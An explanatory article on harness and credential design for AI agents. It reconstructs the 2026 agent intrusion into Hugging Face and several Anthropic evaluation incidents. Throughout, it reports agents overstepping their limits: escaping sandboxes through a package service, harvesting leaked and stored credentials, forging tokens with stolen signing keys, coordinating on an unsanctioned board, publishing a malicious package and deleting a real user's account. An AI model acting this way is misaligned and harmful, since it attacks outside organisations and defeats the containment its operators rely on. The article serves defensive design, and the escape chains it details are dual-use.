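# Designing agent harnesses so that stolen credentials cannot enable escape

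## What an agent harness is and why found credentials matter

An AI agent combines a language model with software, called the harness, that lets the model run programs, edit files and call other services over a network. Most useful work requires credentials, meaning anything a system accepts as proof of permission, such as a password, an API key (a secret string that identifies a program to a service), an access token or a signing key. The harness largely determines which files, networks and credentials the model can access.

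In 2026, some agents acted on systems outside the boundary their operators had set, which security researchers call an escape. They relied heavily on credentials they found along the way. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, partly with user credentials exposed on the public internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

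### How a model becomes an agent

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It cannot edit a file or run a test, and the harness supplies these abilities through a loop, according to *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes one turn of the loop. The harness gives the model descriptions of the available tools, and the model writes a structured request to use one of them. The harness then runs the request on a real computer and returns the result, which may change what the model requests next. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of updating a file. The agent calls a tool to read the file, generates the new content, and calls another tool to write it.

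The model never touches the file. Some piece of the harness does, with whatever permissions that piece happens to have.

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) examines the source code of eleven harnesses, most of them for programming, and defines a harness as everything in an agent except the model. Anthropic's documentation, as quoted in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), likewise calls Claude Code the harness and Claude the model inside it. Testers also use the word in a different sense, for software that feeds benchmark tasks to a finished agent. The smallest harness in the study, Mini-SWE-Agent, is about 100 lines of Python. It has a loop and one tool that runs shell commands, and its only safety features are limits on cost and steps. At the other extreme, OpenAI's Codex has written policy rules, a second model that reviews approval requests, and a sandbox on three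 operating systems. Yet Mini-SWE-Agent's reported scores on a standard test of software repair are in the same range as those of vastly larger harnesses. An agent can work well with almost no confinement, so an operator may not notice that it is missing.

A sandbox is the restricted computer environment in which the agent's code runs. The model usually runs outside it, on its provider's servers. A sandbox may have no network access, access to a few permitted destinations, or access to the whole internet. Secrets can be stored in files inside the sandbox, in environment variables (named values that a program receives when it starts), or in a separate process outside the sandbox.

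In practice the boundary can have gaps. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a sandbox that is off by default and covers only shell commands. The built-in tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules, and various helper programs run with the user's full access. To put all of these behind one boundary, the user has to run Claude Code itself inside a container or a virtual machine.

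*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) separates the sandbox, which sets the enforceable limit, from permissions, which determine what the agent may do inside that limit without asking. Either can fail while the other holds. For example, an agent in a sound sandbox can still destroy files in its own workspace. Credentials can extend this kind of failure to systems outside the sandbox. If the sandbox lets the agent contact a service, and the agent has a key to that service, it can act there without breaching the sandbox. Escape therefore includes the use of access that the sandbox failed to remove.

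### One coding task and the keys around it

Suppose a developer asks an agent on her laptop to fix a failing test in the code of an online shop. The job needs only one folder and the program that runs the tests. The laptop also holds an SSH key (a file that logs her in to the company's servers), a cloud access key, a token for publishing software packages, and a settings file with the shop's database password. She started the harness from her own account, so the operating system treats every file request from the agent as hers. Without further restrictions, the agent can read every credential she can.

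Miller, Yee and Shapiro named this situation. Ambient authority, as Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished*, define it, is authority "exercised, but not selected, by its user". File permissions on Unix are their example. A program that wants to open a file presents no credential with the request, which simply succeeds or fails. The agent on the laptop never has to ask for the developer's authority over her SSH key, because it had that authority from the moment it started. (Object capabilities, the main alternative, work by handing a program an unforgeable reference to each thing it may use.)

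The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, a guide for the university's own users, warns that Claude Code comes with no file restrictions configured and can reach authentication keys once the user approves a prompt or the agent runs a shell command. Even with the sandbox on, the defaults that Anthropic documented in May 2026 let commands read the entire computer except for certain denied directories. Anthropic's later documentation describes a separate setting that hides credential files and environment variables from sandboxed commands, but only those the user remembers to list.

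Many such keys are bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard on the subject, defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use in the same ways as any other holder, without proving control of a cryptographic key. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) compared information under uniform protection to diamonds in a vault, where anyone with a copy of the combination can take any of the diamonds. A bearer token works like that combination, and software can copy it instantly.

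An access token is limited to a scope, which lists the actions and resources it is valid for, and to a period of time. The sample token in the standard lasts 3,600 seconds. A server should refuse a token that has expired or whose scope does not cover the request.

Containment depends on a credential's reach, which is everything its holder can read, change or obtain, including further credentials. Reach can extend well beyond scope, which is what the credential itself permits. For example, a token may only permit reading one private code repository, but if a programmer once saved the password to a shop's customer database there, the token's reach includes the customer records. Saltzer and Schroeder described a version of this problem in which one has to find out whether a user called O'Hara could access a file called X. This requires checking whether he has access now, whether he can change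 the file's permissions, whether he can change who may change them, and so on. Finding a credential's reach requires following the same kind of chain. The result depends on what other people have stored elsewhere, so nobody can determine it from the credential alone.

### Where an agent's credentials come from

The origin of a credential largely settles who is in a position to do anything about it.

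An operator may issue a credential for the task. OpenAI gave its agents a shared credential for an internal store of software packages, and the agents used it "without exploiting a vulnerability" to leave messages for one another. The operator has the most control over this kind of credential because it can often choose the scope and lifetime, but it cannot withhold the credential if the task depends on it.

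Other credentials happen to be in the agent's environment, like the keys on the developer's laptop, although nobody decided that the agent should have them. The operator can remove them or move them out of the sandbox if it knows they are there.

Once an agent has reached another system, it may take the credentials stored there. The agents in the July incident obtained production credentials from Hugging Face's servers. An agent's operator doesn't control how another company stores its credentials, and can only try to stop the agent's traffic from reaching that company's systems. The other company can limit what each credential gives access to.

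People also publish credentials by accident. One of OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a single public dataset. A sandbox can't remove a leaked key from the internet, but the operator can restrict the agent's network access, and the service that issued the key can revoke it once somebody notices the leak.

Finally, an agent can create a new credential by registering an account. In the weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, an agent with administrator rights over OpenAI's package store created a persistent user there. Any agent that can fill in a web form can do much the same on a public sign-up page. Revoking the stolen key may not remove the new account, so responders have to look for it separately.

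A found credential is one that the agent came across in its environment, in a system it reached, or on the public internet, rather than one it was issued for its task. An operator can list every key it has issued to an agent without knowing how many others the agent might find.

### Why a login can replace an exploit

A software exploit uses a flaw to make a program do something its makers never intended. Somebody has to find the flaw, and a patch can close it. Using a credential requires no such flaw. In the standard by Jones and Hardt, the client sends a request with its token, and the server checks the token and serves the request if it is valid. Because every part works as designed, there is nothing to patch, and the log may show only an ordinary request from an account authorized to make it.

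Checking a token establishes only whether it is valid. Surapani and colleagues point out that the user who requested a task, the agent that chooses an action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be separate parties. An agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a particular action because no person delegated that action to it, and the receiving service generally has no way to detect this.

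In the July incident, the agents used credentials together with software vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI, a credential gave access to a vulnerable system, and the vulnerability exposed more credentials. Better handling of credentials would not have removed the vulnerabilities, but it could have limited what the agents gained by exploiting them, since an intruder who breaks into a server that stores no credentials for other servers gains only that server.

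### The question for a designer

Harness designers who plan for stolen credentials assume that the agent misbehaves and ask what it can still do. The design should work whether the cause is a hostile instruction hidden in a web page (prompt injection), a misread task, or a model that pursues its goal by means nobody approved. Surapani and colleagues likewise write that the model planning the work is "not an inherently trusted decision-maker" and that its proposed actions need evaluation against identity, delegation and policy.

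Suppose an agent tries every credential it can get on every system it can contact. Which systems and data can it then read or change, and which further credentials can it obtain? Training a model to leave other people's keys alone is well worth doing, but it does not count towards the answer, because here we assume the training has failed. A designer also cannot expect to prove that the answer is "none". Saltzer and Schroeder observed that preventing all unauthorized use is a negative requirement, and that proving it has been met means showing that every possible threat has been anticipated.

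Designers can intervene at three points, which the package-publishing token on the developer's laptop illustrates. Preventing theft means the agent never reads the token, for instance because a service outside the sandbox holds it and publishes packages on request. Preventing use after theft means the agent has a copy that does not work, either because the token requires a private key kept elsewhere or because the network blocks access to the package registry. Limiting the damage means the copy works, but only for one package and only for ten minutes.

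None of these defenses makes the others unnecessary. Preventing theft does not help with a key that is already on the public internet. Even when it works, an agent that cannot read the publishing token might still ask the outside service to publish a bad package. A check on who holds the token will pass if the operator issued the credential for the task, because the agent is then the rightful holder. The remaining defense is to limit what the token gives access to, but the issuer has to set that limit in advance, so the agent's operator cannot set it for another company's keys.

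The usual rule is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder held that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that it leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. Both reasons apply whether or not the program is malicious, so the rule suits agents, whose motives are hard to establish even afterwards. An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 adopted least privilege as one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Its participants judged it one of the clearest areas of emerging agreement, though not yet an enforceable regulation.

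It is hard to determine in advance what access is necessary for a coding agent. An administrator can list the few files a payroll program needs because they are the same every month, but a coding agent works out what it needs as it goes. For example, a failing test may depend on a database that nobody mentioned. If the operator grants too little access, the agent stalls, and the easiest remedy is to run it under the developer's own account.

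## Credentials in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of how well OpenAI's models could attack software. They copied private datasets that appear to contain test problems and solutions. OpenAI published a technical report in August. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a timeline from July 27, covers the intrusion from the victim's side. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's postmortem, so the two accounts are not fully independent, though they conflict in several places.

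Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, from the early hours of July 9 to the afternoon of July 13. It reconstructed them from logs the agents left on an outside machine, according to its summary, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The true number is probably higher. The agents spent about two and a half of those four and a half days inside Hugging Face, according to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. By OpenAI's count, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the programs that process users' uploaded datasets.

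Most of the attempts failed. *Every credential was a read* (2026), an analysis by Delinea, which sells credential management software, attributes only 271 of the actions to the phases in which the agents moved through Hugging Face's internal systems.

### The course of events from July 8 to 19

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally block such work so that it could see the models' full capabilities. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could install software through JFrog Artifactory, a package service that ran inside OpenAI's network and fetched packages from the internet for them.

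This made the package service an indirect egress path, meaning a permitted service that can relay an agent's requests to other systems. On July 8, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the public internet. On July 9, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. One tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound network rules blocked the connection, and the agent went through the package service instead.

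Once outside, the agents worked from other people's machines and accounts. A customer of the cloud company Modal had put a code-testing application online without a login, and the agents took over the customer's container and ran the intrusion from there. Modal said its own platform and the isolation around the container held. The agents also used an account at a company OpenAI calls Organization 1 for storage, which they accessed with a leaked credential they had found in a public archive of pasted text. Delinea, citing an OpenAI update of July 28, counts exposed credentials for four accounts at four services.

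Hugging Face's and OpenAI's records of these first hours differ. According to Dubach, the earliest command Hugging Face recovered that ran with full control of the outside machine dates from 04:01 UTC on July 9. OpenAI dates the first code execution there to 08:30, so at least one of the two reconstructions has a gap or an error.

Agents in several test runs inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions to their tasks. They found a set of Hugging Face user tokens on July 10 and took the first secrets from its servers early on July 11. They kept expanding their access until Hugging Face cut them off on July 13. That same day, agents also stole the key that OpenAI's package service uses to sign its tokens.

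On July 19, agents running on a different internal model regained administrator access to the package service inside OpenAI, using key material left over from the earlier attack. Agents then read 956 secrets from a cloud store, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and used a publicly known Linux flaw to take over the machine running the package service. An alert at 12:03 UTC started the investigation, and OpenAI began to stop the tests at 17:37. It connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI treats the July 19 events as separate from the chain of events that led into Hugging Face, although the agents regained access using key material left over from that chain.

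### The package-service credential that many workloads shared

Since May, agents had been leaving one another messages in the package service using a credential shared by many of OpenAI's research workloads. On June 26, agents found a previously unknown flaw in the service that let them exchange this ordinary credential for an administrator's. They created two administrator accounts and installed extensions that let them run commands on the service. The shared credential had a modest scope, but the flaw let agents use it to gain access to the whole package service and anything the service could contact.

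Sharing the credential made it harder to monitor and control individual agents. If every workload presents the same credential, an operator cannot tell from the log of its use which agent did what, and has to cut off every agent to cut off one.

Late on July 4, the agents' traffic crashed the service. Responders found the unauthorized accounts on July 5, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable routes and brought a rebuilt service online at 01:16 UTC on July 6. Cyber tests resumed on July 7. At 00:06 on July 8, agents reached an outside website through the rebuilt service.

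The repair, which removed the shared credential and blocked the known route, kept agents out of the administrator role for about a week. On July 9 they obtained anonymous tokens for the service, valid for a year, but failed to turn these into administrator access. They became administrators again only on July 13, through another unknown flaw. The repair could not stop them from reaching the internet, because that depended on the package service's own connection and a different flaw.

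The agents also rebuilt their message board on July 8, without the shared credential. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the research organization METR and a contractor from Redwood Research, reports that agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face on this unsanctioned board. OpenAI had put each test run in its own container, but agents could copy bearer tokens to the board, so a token that one agent found was soon available to agents in other runs.

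### Fourteen user tokens in a public dataset

On July 10, the agent that found the 14 exposed Hugging Face user tokens confirmed that the accounts had write access to the platform and posted the tokens to the board. An agent had already used an exposed Hugging Face token on May 13 to look for a missing file, and on May 26 agents found six more and used them to create a repository and a small web proxy. OpenAI has no evidence that the May 26 activity was connected to the July intrusion.

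A user token lets its holder do what that user can do on the website, such as create a repository or upload a dataset. It is not valid on Hugging Face's internal servers. But Hugging Face's production workers opened uploaded datasets automatically, and flaws in how they did so meant that a token holder could upload a dataset designed to expose a worker's secrets.

The agents probably did not need these particular tokens. Delinea writes that the agent at first had "no credential of any kind" and controlled only the contents of an uploaded file. A token from a newly registered account might also have worked. If so, revoking the 14 tokens on the day they were leaked would have delayed the agents but not stopped them.

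### Secrets in a worker's environment

Hugging Face's dataset loader could fetch data only from web addresses on an allowlist. Agents first tried to make a worker fetch from the cloud's metadata service, which gives a machine temporary credentials for its own identity. According to Delinea, the allowlist blocked every attempt. The agents then used a flaw that made the worker read files from its own disk. The allowlist did not apply to these local reads, as trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) explains.

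At 04:38 UTC on July 11, a worker returned internal configuration from its environment, giving the agents their first production secrets before they had run any code on Hugging Face's machines. According to Delinea, the configuration included cloud keys and a static password for an internal database. Twenty-six minutes later, Hugging Face and cloud credentials were on the message board.

Agents in other test runs then used the credentials. One, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, took a production credential from the board and read ten protected rows of a dataset, although it had not itself broken into anything at Hugging Face. An agent in another run confirmed that a pair of cloud storage keys worked and identified the storage they belonged to. Hugging Face had issued these credentials to a program on its own servers, yet they worked from machines at other companies.

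The database password gave access to an internal database that held operational data for the dataset service. An agent logged in at 19:59 on July 11, six minutes after agents had gained full control of a node in the same cluster, according to Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026). The password had no expiry date and was enough on its own to log in. Hugging Face's audit logs show no changes by the agents, and its network records show no bulk copying.

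The agents' two recorded attempts to connect to the main production database of Hugging Face's public site timed out. The database sat behind a private link, a network connection that only chosen systems can use, and had a list of permitted addresses. OpenAI lists production database credentials among the things the agents took on July 12 but does not specify which database they were for. Even a password for the main database would have been of little use to an agent with no network path to it.

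### Node credentials from the metadata service

Hugging Face runs its workers on Kubernetes, software that spreads programs over a cluster of machines. Each machine is called a node, and each program runs in a unit called a pod. On the afternoon of July 11, a second flaw in dataset processing let agents run their own code inside a worker's pod. From there they could contact the metadata service directly, because the allowlist restricted only the dataset loader. The service gave them temporary credentials for the entire node.

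The access these credentials gave depended on how an agent used them. OpenAI describes an agent on GPT-5.6 Sol that could use them only to read information about its own node and pod. Kubernetes denied its attempts to list other resources and read stored secrets. If that had been the only attempt, the node credential would look well scoped.

Other agents got much further with the same kind of credential. They used the node's identity to obtain new tokens, valid for 24 hours, for the software that manages the cluster's storage. According to trackr.live, that software had permission to create pods anywhere in the cluster. Hugging Face had no policy against pods with access to a node's own files, and by creating such pods the agents gained full control of eleven nodes, according to Intelliway. OpenAI confirms full control of "at least one". The agents could not read the cluster's secrets with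 the node credential, but they could use it to obtain another credential that led to them.

The same node credentials were valid for Hugging Face's cloud provider, but were much less useful there. The provider denied every attempt to change cloud resources because the node's role, the set of permissions attached to the machine, didn't allow it. Hugging Face points out that the agent sent its destructive requests as dry runs, which ask the provider to check a request without carrying it out. A dry run goes through the same permission check as a real request, so the denials are fair evidence that the role would have blocked real requests too. They are weaker evidence that the role would have stopped an agent intent on doing damage, which might have looked for a way around it.

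### One secret object, a VPN key and a connector

At 20:23 on July 11, the agents read a single object, in the cluster's store of secrets, that contained 136 production keys. Delinea quotes Hugging Face as saying that "everything that follows, on this day and the next, descends from it." Each key may have been sensibly scoped, but one permission was enough to read the object, so all 136 were only as safe as the most weakly protected account with that permission.

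One of the keys enrolled machines in Hugging Face's virtual private network (VPN), which connects its internal systems. The agents used it 181 times, each time with a random machine name and a new address. The key carried a label for automated build machines, which gave every enrolled machine access to the build system's internal networks. The key also let the agents bypass the network restrictions around Hugging Face's source code, and they downloaded four private repositories. A key that worked only once, or only from Hugging Face's own build machines, would have been far less useful to them.

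Tailscale, which makes the VPN, argued afterwards that the intrusion had largely succeeded before the agents found its key. skybrian's *Tailscale didn't stop the Hugging Face intrusion* quotes the company's question: "Why were long-lived secret keys accessible at all to anyone?" Tailscale has an obvious interest in shifting attention to the secret store, but the question is fair. The agents already had administrator-level control of nodes, and no VPN can detect a stolen enrollment key unless it also checks where the key is used.

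Another of the 136 keys was the credential for an internal connector, a service Hugging Face used to manage access to its clusters. All the clusters shared this credential, and on each of them it belonged to the group with unlimited administrator rights. Hugging Face concluded that stealing this single credential therefore gave administrator access to every cluster.

OpenAI and Hugging Face differ on what the agents did with the credential. According to Hugging Face's account, as relayed by Delinea, the agents had administrator rights on two clusters within one second and reached most of the clusters that had the same setting. OpenAI describes an agent that used the credential to list about 54 available destinations and then obtained "administrator-equivalent, read-only inventory access" to a cluster. Its summary lists such access to one connected cluster and the creation of a privileged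 pod in another. But elsewhere in the same report, OpenAI describes "administrative and host-level access across multiple Hugging Face clusters".

The two companies' accounts may differ because Hugging Face is describing what the credential permitted, while OpenAI is describing what it could confirm the agents did. Neither company offers this explanation. Hugging Face's account is more useful for someone designing a harness or a cluster, because even if one agent with administrator rights only reads, another with the same rights may do more.

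### Signing keys

A service that issues access tokens usually signs them with a private key so other systems can check that they are genuine. Whoever has the key can make new tokens that look exactly like real ones. Hugging Face observed that "holding the signing key is broader than holding a stolen token." Revoking tokens one by one doesn't help, since the thief can make more.

The agents took such a signing key from Hugging Face's production secrets. According to Delinea, Hugging Face saw forged tokens being used only to read the agent's own private datasets. OpenAI reports that on July 12 an agent used a forged token to download a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account, and that the file belonged to CyberGym, a related benchmark. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but OpenAI's probably deserves more weight on this point because it came later and drew on the agents' own records.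 Both companies' accounts are consistent with a narrow search for test material. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, whose names and files suggest a link to the benchmarks. The signing key did not restrict the agents to such material, and they could presumably have forged tokens for other users' data too.

A private key for Hugging Face's code repositories worked in much the same way. An agent could use it to issue itself a token with write permission, and on July 13 it changed a private repository and opened a draft pull request (a proposed change to the code). Delinea reports that execution policies blocked the agent's attempt to compromise the build system. OpenAI reports that the draft did trigger an automated build job, which sent a signal over the network. The agent's change never reached a release.

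On July 13, after exploiting another previously unknown flaw in OpenAI's package service, agents read the service's signing key, used it to forge an administrator's token, and copied the key to an outside site. Code running inside the service could read the key file, so anyone who could run code there could become an administrator for as long as the key remained valid.

### Which controls held

The table covers the controls and credentials with reported outcomes. The entries on Hugging Face's systems mostly follow Delinea's reading of Hugging Face's timeline.

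| Control or credential | What happened | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound network rules on OpenAI's test machines | Refused a direct internet connection; the agent used the package service instead | Held, but agents went around it | OpenAI |
| Package service as the only way out | Unknown flaws let agents send requests to outside sites | Failed | OpenAI |
| URL allowlist on the dataset loader | Rejected every request to the metadata service; did not cover local files | Held, but agents went around it | Delinea, trackr.live |
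| Cloud permissions of the node role | Refused every change to cloud resources; destructive requests were dry runs | Held | Delinea |
| Permissions on the credential store and cluster keys | Refused 84 operations | Held | Delinea |
| Private link and address list for the main database | Two connection attempts timed out | Held | Delinea |
| Execution policies in the build system | Blocked the compromise, by one account; a build job ran and sent a signal, by the other | Held in part | Delinea, OpenAI |
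| Access from pods to the metadata service | Nothing prevented it, and agents obtained node credentials | Failed | Delinea |
| Permissions of the storage software | Agents could create pods across the cluster | Failed | trackr.live |
| Static password for the internal database | Worked as soon as an agent tried it | Failed | Delinea |
| Shared connector credential | Gave administrator rights on several clusters | Failed | Delinea |
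| VPN enrollment key | Enrolled 181 machines | Failed | Intelliway |

Delinea observes that none of the controls that held on Hugging Face's side depended on anyone noticing the attack in time. Hugging Face's detection software linked the signals into one attack but failed to alert the on-call staff. Access controls that block a request work equally well at any time and against any number of attempts.

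The allowlist and OpenAI's outbound rules call for more caution. Both worked as designed, but each covered one route, and the agents found another within days at most. To judge such a control, a designer needs to know whether the thing it protects has any other way in or out, and a list of blocked attempts does not show that.

The harmless outcome is also limited evidence of what the agents could have done. They were looking for test solutions, and by both accounts they did little for any other purpose. The audit log shows that no agent wrote to the internal database, but not whether one could have, so nobody knows what would have happened if an agent had tried to alter it.

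### Unknown flaws and access already granted

Delinea's main claim is that the agents "never had to defeat an authentication control". It divides the intrusion into twelve steps and says that in ten the agents read credentials and in two they made tokens from material they had already read. But it labels only four of the steps "read". The others include the original upload, running code through a flaw, and several uses of credentials the agents had already read.

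Neither OpenAI nor Delinea describes another software flaw that the agents needed to gain administrator rights on Hugging Face's clusters after they first ran code on a worker. trackr.live describes the stage after the two entry flaws similarly: "Everything after that is credentials." Even the takeover of the nodes relied on a permission to create pods. At OpenAI on July 19, by contrast, agents needed a flaw in Linux to get from a container to the machine beneath it.

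Although the access was "already granted," nobody at Hugging Face had decided that a program for processing datasets should be able to administer clusters. The permissions of separate systems together made this possible, and the agents discovered it by trying combinations. Hugging Face had set up the connector's credential and described that setup as a mistake.

But the incident also shows that software flaws still matter, because the agents would not have reached any of these permissions without them. They needed one unknown flaw in the package service to get out of OpenAI's network, and flaws in Hugging Face's dataset processing to get in. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, notes that the package service's release notes credit OpenAI staff with reporting eight vulnerabilities. The agents did not necessarily use all eight in the July intrusion, but they clearly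 did not depend on one lucky find.

The agents used the flaws to get from OpenAI to the internet, and from there into one of Hugging Face's workers. They then got access to most of the clusters, the VPN and the source code through the credentials and permissions within that worker's reach, not through the flaws.

After OpenAI closed one flaw, the agents soon found another. Less than 47 hours passed between the return of the rebuilt package service and the first visit to an outside site, and the cyber tests were paused for part of that time. Hugging Face drew a similar lesson in a passage that Willison quotes: "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders." If agents can find new flaws this fast, a design that is safe only while its software has no flaws will not stay safe for long. Permissions are easier to plan around because an administrator can list them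 and remove the unnecessary ones before an attack.

With better permissions, each worker would have held only a short-lived token for the dataset it was processing and had no access to the metadata service. The agents could still have exploited the same flaws to run code on the workers and read whatever datasets passed through them, and they might have found some of the test material that way. But they would have had no obvious way to get from there to the connector or the signing key.

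### Hugging Face's remedies

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16 before anyone had identified OpenAI's agents as the source, lists the first repairs. The company closed the flaws in dataset processing and rebuilt the compromised nodes. It revoked the affected credentials, began a wider rotation (replacing secrets with new ones) and tightened the rules on which pods its clusters accept. It also changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

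According to Delinea, the later timeline describes further measures. Hugging Face blocked all pods from reaching the metadata service, so a compromised worker can no longer get its node's credentials through that service. It also moved programs that weren't already using workload identity to that system, in which a program proves its identity and receives temporary credentials, so nobody has to store a permanent key in its environment. An agent that reads such a program's environment may still find a usable token, but the token soon expires.

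Hugging Face also shut down the connector and began to rebuild it. The shared credential was the most damaging single item in the incident. The natural replacement is a separate credential for each cluster, limited to the rights the connector needs there, so that a thief who stole one would gain access to only that cluster. This would help little if the new credentials were all stored in the same secret object, as the old one was with 135 others.

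Hugging Face also plans to enforce network origins more tightly and to build tools that flag tokens used from unexpected locations. The July logs contained plenty of evidence of such use. The agents presented node credentials from two outside hosting companies and enrolled machines in the VPN from a code-testing sandbox, but no system considered the origin when deciding whether to allow the request. An agent that controls a worker can still get around origin checks by sending its requests from that worker.

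Rotating the credentials was probably the most laborious repair. Hugging Face replaced its VPN keys, cloud keys, database credentials and signing keys, including those on clusters the agents had never accessed. It also wiped and rebuilt a core cluster as a precaution. Delinea argues that a company with permanent, shared credentials cannot prove what a thief did not reach, so it has to assume the thief reached everything. Delinea sells an alternative to such credentials, but its reasoning is sound. With a separate, expiring credential for each cluster, Hugging Face could have ruled out a breach of much of its infrastructure from the start.

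OpenAI, for its part, restricted outbound traffic and required virtual-machine sandboxes for high-risk code.

In September, investigators found some of the stolen Hugging Face access keys. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reports that the agents had stored the keys, along with other data, in chains of public short links. The links had stayed online for more than two months, and Hugging Face had not known about that set. It told the investigators that it had revoked all the keys in July.

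## Other incidents: open test networks and over-powerful tokens

OpenAI's agents had to exploit an unknown flaw to reach the internet. Other agents in 2026 did not need to, because the people running the tests had left a connection open, in some cases by mistake and in one case on purpose.

On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began searching the records of past ones. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, among 141,006 test runs, in which a Claude model gained unauthorized access to another organization's production systems. Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations by the time it published, and neither had noticed the access.

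### Four intrusions from tests that should have been offline

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models for their developers, built the environments. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but did not specify which systems it was allowed to attack. Neither company knew that a misconfiguration had left the internet reachable.

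Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 9, 2026) adds a fourth incident, from January. The first search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access, and Anthropic found them in August while assembling records for METR's planned independent investigation. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar severity.

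In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 made no progress against its fictional target and then attacked a real company with nearly the same name. Anthropic says its models generally got in through basic weaknesses, such as weak passwords and unauthenticated endpoints (addresses that serve anyone who sends a request), but does not say which of these let Opus 4.7 in. Once inside, the model collected credentials for the company's application and infrastructure and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In one run it also deleted a user's account.

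Credentials that the model found mattered most in the incident with Claude Mythos 5. By its thirtieth action, the model had reached the internet with credentials it found inside the exercise. It then decided to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and spent most of the session trying to get an account there. Anthropic reports that the model looked for a phone number to register an email address, and tried to use credentials for payment processors to pay for one. It eventually found a free email provider that PyPI accepted.

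Fifteen outside machines installed the package in the hour or so before PyPI removed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in sandboxes to check them for malware. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials to the model, which used them to get into the vendor's live database.

That vendor expected to run hostile code and had a sandbox for it, but the sandbox contained credentials valid for a production system. Hugging Face made a similar mistake when it let a program that opened strangers' files also hold production keys. Anyone who runs a malware scanner should assume that any credential inside it will be stolen, since stealing credentials is one of the main things malware does.

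The exercise automatically shut down the target of the third model, an internal research model, after 24 hours, and the model searched for it. It scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, partly with credentials it read from an exposed debug page (a page that shows developers a program's internal settings). It also used access tokens and passwords to get into a machine near its original target on the network. It stopped when it recognized the name of a real company.

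This was probably luck. When Anthropic re-ran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the re-runs.

In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. The model tried to abort the task, but a misconfiguration in Anthropic's harness stopped the abort command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times. It then got into a third party's machine and found a file listing a password, which gave it administrator access to the system. The model collected more credentials, changed the system's settings to make access easier, and read one person's personal information.

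A working abort command might have prevented this incident. Anthropic tested this by telling the research model that it could end an impossible task without penalty. In every re-run, the model then gave up within four turns of finding that its target was gone. An abort command won't stop a model that continues anyway, but it is easy to provide.

### How open the "open path" was

The September assessment complicates Anthropic's July statement that its models, unlike OpenAI's, had reached the internet "via an open path". Mythos 5 reached it using credentials it had found. The research model and the early Opus 4.6 reached it through machines inside the exercise that had their own internet access. These machines were an indirect egress path, like OpenAI's package service, but here the models did not need an unknown flaw to use it.

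So for three of the four models, an agent could use the path only if it searched for it. An engineer who checked the network by trying to load a website from the agent's own machine might well have concluded that the test was offline. To find the gap, the engineer would have had to try every credential in the exercise and every machine the agent could take over, which in a hacking test means most of the machines.

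Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario and says later disclosures by its other customers concern the same underlying issue, whereas Anthropic says its first three incidents each involved a different scenario. Irregular's post concentrates on the scenario with the clashing company name, which may explain the difference, but the post does not address it.

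That scenario asked the model to help a malicious employee access a production database, and one step was to identify and use private keys. Because the exercise required the models to look for credentials, their behavior is weak evidence of how often an agent with an ordinary task would look for them. It is better evidence of how much the models could do with the credentials they found.

Customers other than Anthropic were also affected. OpenAI (2026) reports in a post on third-party cyber evaluations that one of its models attacked a real website in Irregular's environment because the site's domain matched the fictional target, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular describes a model that moved on to a different site with a similar name, where someone had posted credentials publicly. The two accounts may describe the same run or separate runs. The Star's *Meta AI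 model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Meta as saying that the same kind of misconfiguration let one of its models exploit a vulnerability in a third-party service.

### Why three in 141,006 is not a failure rate

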